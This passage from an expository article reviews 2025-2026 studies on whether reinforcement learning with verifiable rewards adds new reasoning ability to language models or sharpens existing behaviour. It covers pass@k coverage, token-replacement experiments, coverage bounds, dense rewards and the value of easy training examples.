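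Distillation seems to have a different effect from RLVR. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning traces from its much larger model DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled model's pass@k curve was well above the base model's at every k tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns that current RLVR doesn't. The comparison shows that a model of this size can learn to solve more problems than its base version. But DeepSeek-R1 gained some of its skill through reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't rule out that reinforcement learning produces new patterns in a larger model.

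Training with random rewards gives more direct evidence of sharpening. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on two mathematics tests rose after it was trained with random rewards on 100 prompts. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the model must already have had the skill. The same kind of training cut an instruction-tuned Olmo 3 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 86% to about 32%. Clay and colleagues suggest that random rewards reinforce the answers a model already tends to write, which helps only if those answers are usually correct.

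### Replacing 4% of the tokens

Another way to find out what training changed is to generate a single response using both models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside its trained version and compared their top-ranked tokens at every position. They sampled the next token from the base model when the two matched and used the trained model's top choice when they differed.

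The base and trained models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, but using the trained model's choices at those positions recovered 90.5% of its gain on 120 AIME problems (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the method recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models.

Further tests separated the effect of the first word, "Alright", from that of the later choices.

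| Method | AIME pass@1 | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same opening, base model's top token at later disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's top token at all disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The fourth row is 3.7 points higher than the third, so most of the later benefit comes from which token the trained model ranks highest, not from taking a top-ranked token instead of sampling one.

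One AIME problem asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). Setting the first factor to zero gives 67 pairs and setting the second to zero gives 51, but both groups include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the base model misses this overlap, while the trained model and the combined program both check for it.

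A word such as "Wait" often comes before a check like this, but adding the word isn't enough to improve accuracy. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" wherever it started a new section straight after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.5%. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 samples, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3% were openings, pause words or similar markers of reflection.

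### Do few changed tokens mean little learning?

The combined program's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% comes to about 250 replacements per response, each of which changes the context for everything after it. If only 20 of these choices mattered and the base model got each one right half the time, it would get all 20 right about once in a million samples. Changing a few tokens could therefore turn a solution the base model almost never samples into a common one.

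The program also had to run the trained model at every position to find where the two disagreed. The 4% measures how often their top choices differ, not how much the trained model had to learn to make those choices well.

Repeated sampling suggests that the base model's chance of producing a valid trace is usually much better than one in a million. With 256 samples per problem, the base model solved about as many of the AIME problems as the trained model did. Some of its right answers may have been luck, and the two models may have solved different problems. But if most of the trained model's successes depended on traces that the base model would almost never sample, we'd expect the trained model to keep a clear lead.

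The combined program solved 67.5% of problems with 256 samples. That is 6.1 points more than the trained model (confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0) and 5.9 points more than the base model, though the lead over the base model could be due to chance. Mixing whole responses from the two models, with the same pass@1, reached only 61.45%.

The combined program may do better at large k because it keeps more of the base model's variety. In 16 responses to a problem, the base model wrote an average of 15.6 different openings, the combined program 9.7, and the trained model 3.2. The trained model's choices can therefore help solve problems that the trained model often misses on its own. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that reinforcement learning created solutions unavailable to the base model.

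### Where training raises coverage

The best evidence for discovery comes from tests on which a trained model still outperforms its base model when both are sampled many times. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once in three studies from 2026.

| Starting model and test | Samples per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base, BoxNet | 1,024 | 34% | 51% |
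| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, search questions | 64 | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 256 | 40.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 256 | 26.7% | 45.6% |

The BoxNet result is the clearest of these for a base model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection. Its pass@1 also rose, from 3.8% to 9.9%. In mathematics, the study mostly found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues, with a higher pass@1 but a lower pass@1024 after training.

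Training can raise coverage without adding any new strategy. If a model uses the right strategy for a problem in one of every 5,000 samples on average, it has an 18.5% chance of using it at least once in 1,024 samples. If training makes the strategy ten times more common, that chance rises to 87%. But if training suppresses a strategy that other problems need, coverage on those problems falls. Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which explains how the same training can expand coverage on one test and shrink it on another.

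A language model sorted the base and trained models' solutions to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 responses per question from each. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's samples for that question. On one programming question, 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, while none of the base model's did.

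Sixteen samples are too few to show that the base model lacked a strategy. If the model used a strategy 5% of the time, 44% of 16-sample sets would not include it. These results are good evidence that training can make an uncommon strategy dominant, but they only weakly support the claim that it creates new strategies.

*ProRL* (2025) reported wider coverage after more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, mainly on tasks where the starting model had done badly. That model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so it wasn't a base model. The 2025 cross-domain study provides a more direct test with its zebra puzzles, on which both trained Qwen2.5 models stayed ahead of their base versions.

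### Search agents and teacher traces

Training might add more on tasks that require several searches, because later searches depend on earlier results. For example, an agent must find out who directed a film before it can look up the director's nationality. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions using pass@(k,T), the share of problems solved in k attempts with at most T rounds of searching. The results in the table are for T = 5.

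After reinforcement learning on 200 questions, the model solved five problems it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems that the training didn't cover, the model gained three and lost three, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so it was not a base model.

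Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions. It solved nine test problems that the fine-tuned model missed, and the fine-tuned model solved only one that it missed. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. The fine-tuned model also used far fewer distinct sequences of searches. Zhai and colleagues describe the result as an expansion of capability, but they attribute the agent's improvement to reweighting strategies that the starting model already had.

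The two AIME rows in the table come from *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In each of three rounds, the researchers sampled the model up to 256 times per problem to find which problems it could solve. They then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems that it rarely or never solved, and trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

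Across five starting models and three tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points when training included a teacher's solutions, but fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. The teacher's solutions add outside information, so we can't credit the gain to reinforcement learning alone. Most of the starting models were also already tuned, and some baseline scores look too low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% with one sample on AIME 2024, and Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on MATH500 was 17.7%, about half what Yue and colleagues measured. Better formatting or more complete responses could explain part of the improvement.

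### Beyond the pretraining range

The synthetic school and zoo problems give a more controlled test because the base model was pretrained on a known range of 2 to 10 operations. Zhang and colleagues trained that model with GRPO in four separate runs, on problems with 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, and 17 to 20 operations.

On problems within the pretraining range, all four trained versions had a higher pass@1 than the base model, but none had a higher pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that size and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 42% in pass@128 when the training problems were of suitable difficulty, just beyond the pretraining range.

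The parser accepted a solution only if every required quantity was correct, so lucky answers can't explain these gains. The experiment is therefore the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can make valid traces practical to sample.

More accurate single steps could produce such a result. Suppose that training raises per-step accuracy on an 18-step problem from 0.6 to 0.9. The chance of a valid trace rises from about 0.01% to 15%, and pass@128 rises from 1.3% to almost 100%. Making each step 1.5 times as likely to be right therefore makes a valid trace about 1,500 times as likely. The same training can look like sharpening when single steps are measured and like discovery when whole solutions are measured.

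Zhang and colleagues argue that their results reconcile the two views. Within the pretraining range, pass@128 was already close to 100%, so it had almost no room to rise. This explains why training didn't improve results on easy tests such as MATH500, where the base model had little left to gain. It doesn't explain the result on AIME, where Qwen3-4B-Base still failed 38% of the problems after 256 samples and training didn't raise coverage. The training problems may have been too easy or too hard, but that experiment didn't vary their difficulty.

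All these comparisons use open models with between 100 million and 32 billion parameters. None includes pass@k curves for the base version of a leading commercial model, so they don't show how much a longer training run would add to a much stronger base model.

### Learning from rare successes

A GRPO group provides no signal when all its samples fail, so learning depends on how often the model already succeeds. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight samples contain at least one success. That share falls to 0.8% at a success rate of 0.1%, and to about one group in 125,000 at a success rate of one in a million.

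Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this dependence into a lower bound on the number of samples. They measure coverage by

C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x), over all prompts x and responses y

Here π_base is the base model's distribution, and π* is the distribution that training aims for. It has the best balance between a high reward and staying close to the base model, where a constant β sets the penalty for moving away. A larger C means worse coverage. Apart from constant factors, the number of samples that any algorithm in their framework needs is at least

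min(C, e^(R/β))

where R is the largest possible reward.

For a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, C has a simple form. The target distribution multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/β) and then rescales. If q is the base model's total probability of a correct response on its hardest prompt, this gives

C = e^(1/β) / (q × e^(1/β) + 1 − q)

When β is small, C is close to 1/q. For example, q = 0.001 and β = 0.05 give a value of about 1,000.

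Foster and colleagues prove the bound for a simplified class of models, which includes networks where training changes only the last layer. An algorithm can be designed to check fewer responses, but it must still sample as many as the bound requires. Under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores step by step can rely on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. For example, if a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, the coverage ratio is about a million for the whole trace but 2 for each step.

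### Rewards for partial progress

Training can use this difference by rewarding partial progress. Clay and colleagues compared sparse rewards, which depend only on the final result, with dense rewards, which also give credit for getting closer. Their first task was to reproduce an exact film quote. With sparse rewards, Qwen2-7B's success rate rose from 3.5% to 99.9%, but Qwen3-1.7B's rose only from 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B never wrote the quote in 10,000 samples, before or after training. When the reward instead measured how closely the output matched the quote, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%.

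They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the AIME problem with the two overlapping groups of pairs. The dense reward gave credit for five parts of the known solution, and another language model checked for those parts. They also made two altered versions of the starting model, one trained further on the correct answer and one trained to suppress it.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
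|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training on the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Correct answer suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour with almost no support in the starting model. The AIME result is a weak example of this, because the unaltered model already solved the problem in 3.9% of samples. At that rate, 128 samples would include at least one right answer 99% of the time. When the right answer had disappeared from the samples, the dense reward didn't restore it, though the model earned more partial credit.

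Low coverage can't fully explain the poor result with sparse rewards either. At a success rate of 3.9%, about 27% of groups of eight samples would contain at least one right answer, and Qwen2-7B learned the film quote from a similar starting rate. The experiment also trained and tested on a single problem, with a reward based on its solution. The result is good evidence that partial credit can speed up learning, but it doesn't establish how well partial credit works on problems without a known solution.

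Zhang and colleagues could reward correct steps more generally because their parser works on every synthetic problem, though ordinary mathematics problems don't come with such a parser. Adding rewards for correct steps to the usual reward for the final answer raised pass@1 by 4% to 5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations and reduced errors in how the solutions connected the quantities.

### Why easy examples help

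Easy problems can provide early successes without a reward for each step. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model is given the links of two separate chains and a starting point on one of them, and has to name the last point on that chain. A model can solve this by following one link at a time, but the reward depends only on the final answer. Examples that start near the end of the chain are easy because they need few steps.

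A simplified one-layer transformer provably learns to follow the links in a chain efficiently if enough of its training examples are easy. What it learns also works on longer chains. Without easy examples, learning becomes infeasible as the chains grow, and the model's behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose an untrained model follows one of the two chains but switches to the other by mistake at 10% of steps. In a two-step problem, staying on the right chain at the first step raises the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 90%. In a 40-step problem, later switches reduce that gain to less than 0.02 percentage points, so the final reward gives almost no information about whether the first step was right.

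Ran-Milo and colleagues also report experiments with Qwen models on mathematics that support the claim that easy examples are important. Their proof, though, covers a much simpler model that starts with some ability to take correct steps.

Pretraining can supply that starting ability. In another experiment with the synthetic problems, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, while any problems from a second setting had only two. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning on both settings did not transfer the skill to the second. At 1%, the model could solve problems of up to 20 operations in the second setting after the same reinforcement learning.
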